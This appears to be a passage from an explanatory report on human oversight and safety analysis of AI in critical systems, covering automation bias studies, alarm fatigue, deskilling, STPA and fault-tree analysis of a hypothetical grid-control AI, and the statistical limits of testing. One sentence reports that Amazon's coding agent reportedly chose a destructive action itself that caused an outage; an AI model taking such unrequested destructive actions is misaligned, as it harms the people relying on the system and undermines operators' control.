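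None of the errors remaining in the final medical records was rated as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 5%. Yesil points out that a hospital that counted edits would have learned nothing about the errors its doctors missed.

At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written discharge summaries than of other summaries. Senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A second reader can therefore help, but only if they don't assume the first has already checked.

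### People also reject good advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

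After seeing the AI's opinion, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often, 25% of the time. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed theirs about 20% of the time, and those with the most did so 16% of the time. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a high rate isn't always a sign of too much trust.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, they looked at what happened when the AI contradicted a participant's first answer:

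| Result, as a share of these disagreements | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Refused the AI's correct answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow the AI into a mistake, but just as likely to reject its help. Their military and AI training might explain the first result, but they were also better at the task. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets were still less likely to follow the AI into a mistake after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to be trained, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from training.

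When an AI system is accurate, operators can cause more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Suppose an operator and an AI system disagree 1,000 times, and the AI is right 900 of those times. Rejecting half of the correct advice would cause 450 errors, while rejecting all of the wrong advice would prevent at most 100.

The US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. In 2003, by contrast, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. Neither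 case involved modern AI.

Doctors may also be wasting good advice from language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though the model performed well on its own. The doctors may have distrusted its answers or asked it the wrong questions.

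### Why people stop responding to alarms

People have reason to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Suppose a nurse hears 100 alarms in a 12-hour shift, only one of which is real, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking all of them would take five hours, so the nurse has to let some wait. If the nurse promptly checks only a third of the alarms, help comes quickly in about 33% of emergencies, even if the detector catches 99% of them.

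In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This saves effort on false alarms, but it can be disastrous when people ignore the rare true alarm that signals a cardiac arrest.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012. It named alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms because they hear so many, as the most common contributing factor. Most of the alarms came from ordinary medical devices, not AI. The commission cited estimates that 85–99% of hospital alarms needed no action. The share of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model that needed no action at Michigan was in the same range.

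Better AI could reduce false alarms, but people may then be too ready to assume that nothing is wrong when it raises no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose one model is wrong in 5% of cases and its users catch 60% of the errors, so errors get through in 2% of cases. A better model is wrong in 1% of cases, but its users check less carefully and catch only 10% of the errors, so errors get through in 0.9% of cases. The better model is still safer, but anyone who assumed that its users would keep catching 60% of errors would expect only 0.4%.

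The cadet experiment could not measure this kind of complacency, because participants always answered before the AI did. Most of the trials with doctors tested how they responded to bad advice rather than to the absence of a warning, so there is less evidence on whether people notice when a system fails to raise an alarm.

### Taking over after months of doing nothing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with human backups in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens, so the operator gets the hardest cases after little practice on easier ones. If software handles 99% of the 200 voltage problems that a control room used to deal with each year, the staff handle only two, and some shifts might handle none.

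In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do. No AI was involved. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

It is less clear whether AI has already made doctors worse at working alone. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the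 three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI.

Other changes could explain much of this fall. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier, as one expert told Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The results with AI switched on also point to another cause. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for those examinations, lower than before the clinics had AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, so the rate with AI should have risen if nothing else had changed.

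A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm wide. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors did better while using AI, but the improvement didn't clearly last. An editorial on a Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, was also reassuring.

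The Norwegian results are still consistent with a modest loss of skill, though probably a smaller one than the Polish study suggested. Findings from colonoscopy may also not apply to other jobs. The Norwegian doctors still did the whole examination themselves while AI highlighted possible polyps, whereas a grid operator whose software runs the network may go months without practising at all.

### Training and better screens

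A general course on AI's weaknesses is not enough, as the Pakistani trial showed, but changing what doctors see on the screen can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation by three other language models, shown as a score and a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

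Language models often share errors, so all three of the traffic light's raters could approve the same wrong diagnosis. A doctor who had learned to rely on the light might also check less carefully.

Asking AI to explain itself is a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The paper also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Making the output easier to check therefore seems more useful. NYU Langone did this by adding a link to every fact in its AI-written summaries.

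In industrial plants, CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, an engineer might touch a pump that the AI rates as healthy and feel it vibrating. Airport security has a good way to keep people alert for rare events. Software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which gives screeners practice and lets managers measure how many they miss.

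### The school in Minab

Military targeting in the 2026 war on Iran is the most serious disputed case of people quickly approving machine-assisted decisions. US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. According to Kahn and colleagues, an army unit using Maven before the war needed only 20 people to perform about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war.

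Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Palantir's Maven software had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

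The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public doesn't know whether AI selected or ranked the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long they had. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers work at once and may have prepared targets in advance, so the average is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on this strike. Even if a person made the final decision, they could have relied on bad information from software, other people or both.

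### When approval only moves the blame

Human approval reduces risk most clearly when the reviewer can check the machine's conclusion independently and has time to act on the result. A nurse can take a patient's pulse again, and an engineer planning next year's grid can run a conventional calculation. Approval probably adds very little protection when an operator has 18 seconds to decide, sees only a recommended action and a confidence score, and must justify every rejection but never an acceptance.

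Operators have an incentive to accept the software's output. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An operator who visibly overrides the software and causes a blackout is therefore likely to be blamed more than one who follows procedure and lets the software make the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues also warn that official procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Senior commanders or managers would then be at fault, even if an operator formally made the decision.

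The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. When Amazon's coding agent was involved in an outage, the company blamed "user error", although the agent had reportedly chosen the destructive action itself.

An organisation can test whether reviewers are really checking a model's recommendations by planting a few errors. Without such a test, 10,000 acceptances in a row could mean either that the model is almost perfect or that nobody is really checking. Approval without checking can be worse than no approval step, because managers who believe that someone is watching may leave out the automatic limits that would have stopped an error.

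## How do engineers look for such failures before deployment?

People miss many errors once a system is running, so engineers try to find the dangerous ones during design. Two older methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees, mainly show what happens when a part breaks. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also covers harm that occurs even when every part works as intended. It therefore suits AI better, but its results depend heavily on who does the analysis, and it gives no probabilities.

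### Starting from a broken part

The example for all three methods is a hypothetical AI system that manages electricity shortages in a city. It decides which districts to disconnect, and opens and closes their circuit breakers itself.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components and works upwards. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes five steps. Engineers divide the system into components, write down what each one is for, list the ways it could fail, score each failure and choose countermeasures. They usually calculate the score by multiplying ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

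| Component | How it fails | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker | Stays closed when told to open | Too little demand cut | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 |
| Demand sensor | Keeps sending an old reading | Wrong amount cut | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 |
| AI's computer | Crashes | Nobody disconnected | 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 |

This gives the engineers a ranked list of problems, with the sensor at the top. The ranking is crude, because a crash of the whole computer scores barely higher than one stuck breaker. Engineers using FMEA also consider failures one at a time, so they can easily miss two that are dangerous only in combination.

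To build a fault tree, engineers pick one bad outcome, such as a hospital losing all power, and work back through its causes, joining them with AND if all of them must happen and with OR if any one is enough. They can then use the tree to find the smallest combinations of events that would cause the outcome. If they know how often each event occurs, they can also calculate the outcome's probability. The method dates from work at Bell Laboratories on the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015).

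Both methods have trouble with accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples, none of them attributed to AI. The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew this happened, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, so the software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Ferries move cars with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, so an FMEA might have revealed no fault in it.

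Engineers could add "AI picks the wrong district" to the FMEA table, and some versions of FMEA cover incorrect software behaviour. But the table wouldn't help them work out when a district is the wrong one, and they would have to guess the likelihood score.

### Who controls what in a power shortage

STPA, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed since 2004, treats accidents as failures of control. They happen when the people and machines controlling a system fail to keep it out of dangerous states, whether or not a part has failed.

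The analysis begins with the losses that everyone wants to prevent. For the load-shedding system, these could be:

- L1: people die or are injured
- L2: the whole city loses power.

Next come the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H1: demand exceeds supply for longer than the grid can tolerate (L1, L2)
- H2: a site that needs electricity to keep people alive has none (L1)
- H3: homes go without heating for dangerously long in cold weather (L1).

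Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list short. They also advise leaving out causes, such as "the sensor fails", because a team that starts from one cause tends to overlook others.

The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. In words, it looks like this:

| Controller | Orders | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Tells the grid company which sites to protect | A report after each shortage |
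| Operator | Tells the AI how many megawatts (MW) to cut, and can cancel its plan | Total demand, grid frequency, megawatts cut |
| AI | Opens or closes the breaker for each district | Each district's demand from sensors, each breaker's position, a list of hospitals |

The AI's commands operate the breakers, and the customers are at the bottom of the diagram. Drawing it already exposes a flaw, because customers can phone the grid company but their calls reach neither the operator nor the AI. A nursing home whose generator has failed could spend an hour on the phone while the AI keeps its district disconnected.

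The AI is the controller here, but it can also be controlled, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. A fuller diagram would therefore include the vendor that trains and updates the model. The vendor can also give unsafe orders, such as an order to install a new version on the coldest day of the year.

### Four kinds of unsafe order

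An order is rarely dangerous in itself, because its effect depends on the circumstances. STPA teams go through each order in the diagram and look for circumstances in which it would create a hazard, in four ways. For the order to disconnect a district, the results might include:

| Kind of unsafe order | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI disconnects nobody although reserves have run out | H1 |
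| Given wrongly | It disconnects a district whose hospital has no working generator | H2 |
| Given wrongly | It disconnects a district whose solar panels produce more than the district uses | H1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It reconnects one district before disconnecting the next | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | It reconnects a district while supply is still short | H1 |
| Applied too long | It leaves a district disconnected for nine hours in a frost | H3 |

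Each example has to describe the real circumstances, not the AI's estimate of them, because the next step is to explain how the two could differ. Leveson and Thomas consider the four kinds provably complete, but a team can fill in every row and still miss a dangerous set of circumstances.

Engineers can reverse an entry to get a safety rule, such as "the AI must not disconnect a district whose hospital has no working generator". Finding out how the AI could break that rule is harder and more useful than writing it.

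### A hospital that moved

Suppose the AI disconnects district 12, which has a hospital. The team works backwards to find what assumption would make this look like a good choice. The obvious one is that district 12 has no hospital.

The AI could believe this even if the software, the sensors and the breakers all work. The health department sends the grid company a list of hospitals every January, so the list would not include the building the hospital opened in district 12 in March. The sensors report only how much electricity the district uses, so the live data would not correct the mistake. The list could also go out of date without any hospital moving, if engineers rewired the network so that the hospital's supply ran through another district's breaker.

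Texas had a similar problem in February 2021, without AI. During a severe freeze, utilities cutting demand disconnected natural gas facilities that supplied power stations. Many of the gas facilities had never registered as critical customers. Disconnecting them reduced the gas supply and made the power shortage worse.

The scenario leads to specific requirements:

1. The grid company must name a person who is responsible for the list.
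2. It must update the list before it connects a hospital or moves one to a different breaker.
3. The AI must not disconnect a district whose entry nobody has confirmed in the past 30 days.

The third requirement creates a new danger. If the database stopped updating, every entry would eventually be more than 30 days old, and the AI would disconnect nobody while the grid collapsed. This is the first kind of unsafe order in the table. The rule therefore also needs to require the operator to take over if too few districts have confirmed entries, and to disconnect districts in a fixed sequence that staff have checked by hand.

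Requirements like these are also easy to test. For example, the grid company could add a fictional hospital to its planning records and measure how long the AI takes to start protecting it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes the same benefit for a hospital robot.

### Counting megawatts and not people

In another scenario, the AI knows exactly where everyone is and still makes a terrible choice. Its objective is to cover the shortage by disconnecting as few megawatts as possible. One freezing night, the city is 60 MW short, and there are two options:

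- a district of electrically heated flats, which uses 60 MW and has 60,000 residents
- an industrial estate and a shopping area, which together use 66 MW and have 2,000 people in them.

The AI chooses to disconnect the flats because this option cuts 6 MW less. The best option doesn't change during the nine-hour shortage, so the flats stay disconnected all night. The operator sees a plan that cuts exactly 60 MW and has no reason to cancel it.

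Counting people instead of megawatts would not fully solve the problem. The AI could disconnect one district of 60,000 people for nine hours, or nine such districts for an hour each. Both options add up to 540 megawatt-hours and 540,000 person-hours, so the AI would have no reason to prefer either. But losing heating for an hour is only uncomfortable, while losing it for nine hours on a freezing night can kill an elderly resident.

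The team could derive at least two requirements from this. The AI must not leave any district disconnected for more than two hours in freezing weather unless the operator decides otherwise. The operator's screen must also show how many people are without power and for how long, because the operator is the only person who could stop the problem and can't see it from a display of megawatts.

The two-hour limit might be impossible to keep. In Texas, the cuts were so large that many utilities could not rotate them, and some homes had no power for days. Leveson and Thomas recommend adding rules for what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For example, a rule could require the company to warn residents in time for the city to open heated shelters if a district has to stay disconnected for longer than two hours.

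### What a fault tree adds

STPA shows how the hospital could lose its supply, but not how likely this is. A small fault tree helps estimate the likelihood. The probabilities below are invented and apply to one power shortage.

- The hospital has no power if both of these happen (AND):
  - its generator doesn't start: 1 in 100
  - its district is disconnected, which happens if either of these occurs (OR):
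    - the breaker opens by itself: 1 in 10,000
    - the AI disconnects the district by mistake: unknown, *p*

If the causes are independent, the chance that the hospital has no power is about:

0.01 × (0.0001 + *p*)

| Chance of the AI's mistake (*p*) | Chance that the hospital has no power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 20 | About 1 in 2,000 |

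The tree is useful even though *p* is unknown. Both routes to disaster require the generator to fail. If monthly tests cut its failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, disaster would be a fifth as likely in every row of the table. STPA might well have produced a requirement to test the generator, but it wouldn't have shown how much the tests would help.

The tree is almost useless for estimating the actual risk, though, because its answer varies by a factor of 500 depending on a number that nobody knows. Unlike breakers, which have long failure records, a newly trained model has no record, and whether testing can supply one is a separate question.

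There may be no single probability of failure to estimate. Leveson and Thomas object that fault trees treat failures as random events, which software errors are not. An AI managing a power grid could disconnect a hospital in every shortage if the hospital is missing from the list of sites that must keep power, and perhaps never if it is listed. An average failure rate across many hospitals would therefore not describe the risk to any one of them.

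The causes may not be independent either. Extreme cold can push the AI outside its training data and also thicken the generator's diesel fuel.

Estimated failure rates can be badly wrong for new hardware too. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected one dangerous malfunction in 10 million flight hours. Two happened within two weeks in 2013.

### Which method finds more?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. The independent evidence is more mixed.

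Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups. Each group used all three methods, one on each of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers then pooled all the software safety requirements the students had found and calculated the share found with each method.

| Method | Share of requirements found | Average time |
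|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but also took the longest. It found about 23% of them per hour of work, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees, so much of its lead over FMEA could come from the extra time. The students were also beginners, and experienced engineers might get different results.

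Sulaman and colleagues had one analyst apply FMEA and another apply STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system. The two methods found nearly the same number of hazards, 21 and 22. FMEA found eight that STPA missed, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. The paper reports nine that only STPA found, but its own matching of the two lists leaves 11. STPA's descriptions of the causes were more detailed, especially for communication errors. But because each method had only one analyst, the differences could come from the analysts as much as the methods.

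In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) is more cautious than the handbook and acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. She considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues the best comparison between STPA and HAZOP, a method in which a team looks for deviations from normal operation, such as "no flow" in a pipe. An experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is good evidence that a long list of recommendations can omit a serious flaw, but weaker evidence that STPA is better in general, because the plant had already had an accident that HAZOP missed.

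About 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration and experts from other agencies have also tried STPA on real aircraft systems. They found flaws that teams using standard methods had overlooked, according to *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Most also thought it would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that did not use AI repeatedly pushed their noses down. But the specialists already knew about the crashes, which makes the problems much easier to see, and Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

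A grid company would do best to use both kinds of method. STPA could find the outdated list and the bad objective, while FMEA and fault trees would help engineers decide which breakers, sensors and generators to improve first.

### Different analysts, different dangers

Two STPA teams can study the same system and reach different results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that the control structure depends on the analysts' perspective. Every later step depends on that structure, so a team that left the vendor out of the load-shedding diagram would never consider a badly timed update.

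Language models doing the analysis also produce different results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a test in which five models ran STPA on a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe orders per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Both models are now old, and the longer list isn't necessarily better, since it could contain more trivial or repeated entries.

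Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, consider this variation normal for such methods, which they value partly because other people can check the analysts' judgements. This defence is reasonable if those checks are carried out.

Good analysts are scarce. Thomas and Van Houdt report that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator, and that learning this role usually takes years of practice on large projects. In 2024, the FAA had too few staff with this experience and no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA analysis.

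A long list without probabilities is also hard to act on. Teams can rank unsafe orders by the losses they could cause, but 183 entries may include dozens that could kill someone. With a limited budget, engineers still have to judge which are most likely to happen.

The most serious limit is that engineers can't list an interaction they haven't imagined. Engineers who applied STPA to cooperating driverless vehicles found that working out the causes was the hardest step. As with other methods, how complete that step was depended on the team's expertise and imagination (*Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019)). Before the blackout of April 2025, a team studying load shedding in Spain might not have thought to include the possibility that it would disconnect customers while the voltage was already too high.

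### Exercises and near misses

Stress exercises can reveal problems that a team would not think of in a meeting. The grid company could run its AI on recorded data from the worst freeze in 50 years, cut off half the sensors, and have the real operators respond without knowing what is coming. The company might discover that the phone number for the hospital no longer works, or that two people each think the other is allowed to stop the AI.

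Exercises that involve many organisations can expose conflicts between their plans. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked roughly 50 financial firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock, then compared their answers. Some funds were counting on loans that banks in the exercise said they would refuse.

Engineers can take failure scenarios from near misses instead of having to imagine them. In the fault tree above, the generator fails once in every 100 times the hospital needs it. For each time the hospital goes dark, there would therefore be about 99 times when it lost its supply but the generator started. A company that investigated only the dark hospital would miss these other cases, any one of which could have revealed the outdated list.

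Those warnings have to reach people who can use them. In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The accident report didn't blame AI. Everyone at the plant believed that a liquid used to warm up the reactor could not react with the catalyst inside. This had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Leveson reports that the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, without an explosion, yet the hazard analysts at Moerdijk still assumed that the liquid and catalyst could not react.

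In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a hilltop. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. NASA has since run a confidential reporting system for the whole US industry, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A grid operator who expects to be punished for overriding an AI has much less reason to report that the AI nearly disconnected a hospital.

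## Can testing show that such a system is safe enough?

Testing can show that a system is moderately reliable in conditions like those of the test, but nobody can test for long enough to show that a disaster will happen less than once in a billion hours. AI makes the problem worse, because its most dangerous errors may appear only in rare conditions and its makers keep changing it. Trials on live data, mathematical proofs and written safety arguments can help, but none can fully establish on its own that a system is safe enough.

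### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that fits a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

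*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who runs *n* trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the same claim needs about 47,000 trials.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

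A common limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Widely used AI also builds up hours quickly. If 500 hospitals run the same model day and night, a failure rate of one in a million hours means about four failures a year.

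### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long flight software would have to be tested to show that it fails no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing.

| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
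|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for good statistics, because one failure is very little evidence. Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such systems.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one program's first six bugs and estimated that its programmers would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it does less good. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

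Systems that make few decisions can be tested much faster. If a system makes one decision an hour and a computer can replay each in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 32. At one decision a day, they shrink to 16 months. Some AI systems could be replayed this quickly. At a tenth of a second per patient, a triage model could rank 30,000 recorded patients in under an hour. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also determine whether each answer was right, which can take much longer. For triage, they would need to know what happened to all 30,000 patients.

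Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system that has not yet failed will keep working. If an observer knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 10% chance of lasting another year.

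### Can earlier evidence fill the gap?

Engineers usually have other knowledge, such as how the developers worked and how similar products performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but show that this earlier evidence has to be extremely strong. In one of their examples, an observer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that it will last a million hours. The observer would essentially have to believe the claim before the test began.

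A developer's good record doesn't justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

A better reply is that some software is simple enough to have no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good development practices are evidence for the chance that software is fault-free, its "probability of perfection", and not for any particular failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a cautious way to use such evidence. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, then make the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs. Salako (2025), in *Conservative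 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, uses assumptions of this kind to derive the worst-case chance that software will keep working.

For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program has no faults, but have no idea how often it would fail if it had any. It then passes 10,000 tests. Even on the most pessimistic assumptions, it has a 97% chance of passing the next 10,000 and a 93% chance of passing the next 100,000. Without the initial belief, those chances would be about 50% and 9%.

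This argument works well for a short program that shuts down a pump when the pressure gets too high. It helps much less with machine learning, because the calculation starts from the probability that the system is perfect. That probability is practically zero for a sepsis model or a demand forecast, which everyone expects to be wrong sometimes. The argument could still apply to a simple conventional program that checks the model's output.

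Littlewood and Strigini also argue that the limit of what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible, but requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was required to fail no more than once in every ten million times it was needed. For a newer reactor design, the requirement was once in a billion.

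### Why the rule is too generous to AI

The rule of three works only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a grid controller handles 30,000 recorded hours without a mistake, and 30 of those hours were emergencies. The full record supports a claim of at most one failure per 10,000 hours. But the controller was tested on only 30 emergency hours, so it could still fail in as many as 10% of such hours.

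The trials must also be independent. At one decision every five minutes, 30,000 dispatch decisions cover only 104 days, perhaps all in a single summer. One hot week would supply about 2,000 fairly similar decisions.

Each update restarts the count of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault could do. If a vendor retrains a model every three months, each version runs for about 2,200 hours. Even if a version ran that long without failing, this would only support a claim of one failure in 730 hours. Pooling data from 500 hospitals would support a claim of one in 365,000 hours, provided that every hospital noticed and reported its failures.

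Users' behavior changes as well. If nurses check the model's output less carefully after the trial, more errors will reach patients even though the model is the same.

A simulator can supply more emergencies, but probably not surprises like the Spanish blackout. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about long simulated tests in general, argue that as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is correct.

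Nuclear early warning is the extreme case because there has never been a real attack to test it on. Supporting a claim of 99% detection would take about 300 attacks, all detected. Test launches are only a partial substitute, since they usually involve one or a few missiles rather than a mass attack. False alarms are easier to study because every day without an attack is a chance to observe one. Even so, it would take 82 years without a false alarm to support a claim that they occur no more than once in 10,000 days.

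### Trials on live data

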